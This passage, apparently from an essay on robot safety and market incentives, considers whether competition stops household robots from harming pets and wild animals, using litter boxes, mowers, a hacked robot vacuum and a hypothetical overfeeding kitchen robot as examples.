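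An automatic litter box should be an even better case for Russell, because every buyer has a cat and the cat goes in among the machine's moving parts. If the machine closed on a cat, the owner would soon find out and know the cause. Tracing the harm to the maker could be harder. When several online sellers offer the same machine under different names, a bad review of one doesn't reach buyers of the others, and a seller with no reputation has little to lose. The owner might also learn of the danger only when the cat dies. A sensor set to detect the weight of an adult cat could miss a kitten, and a household with only adult cats would never discover the fault.

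Some failures leave no visible sign. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (2024) reports that hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and gained access to live video from inside people's homes. A vacuum can clean well while secretly sending out pictures, so an owner who cares about the harm and could buy another brand may not know there is anything to complain about.

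### Which harms the market may miss

General-purpose household robots don't yet have a record like the mowers', because the machines that have spent years around animals mostly do one job each. Formal standards only partly make up for this. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with dangers to people but includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, so it can cover a family's cat but not a wild hedgehog.

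Competition best prevents harms that are sudden, obvious and borne by the customer, like Newton's. Russell's example is of this kind, and he is probably right that a manufacturer would go to great lengths to avoid the headline. His prediction that one accident would end the industry is much less certain. The survival of vacuums and mowers shows that buyers will tolerate a good deal of lesser harm from a useful machine, but it doesn't refute him, because none of these machines has caused anything as shocking as a roasted pet.

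Rudner and Toner worry most about faults that tests don't reveal because the harm builds up slowly or appears only when many machines are in use. They think faults in simple, narrow applications are unlikely to do major harm, since people will often detect them quickly and the rest will probably do limited damage. But few household machines have a narrower job than the mowers, and the injuries they caused went largely uncounted until researchers and rescue centres looked for them.

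A kitchen robot could harm a cat slowly. It might overfeed her by 5 percent at every meal because a cat with a full bowl doesn't interrupt the cooking. She would seem content for years, and when she became ill, the family and the vet would probably blame her age. Only someone who compared thousands of households with and without the robot would be likely to find the cause. The manufacturer might have the data for this comparison, but publishing the result would reduce its sales.

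A neighbour's cat is even less protected. If the robot leaves a bowl of cleaning fluid by the back door and the cat drinks from it, she will probably fall ill at home, where nobody knows about the bowl. Her owners also can't return the robot, because they didn't buy it.
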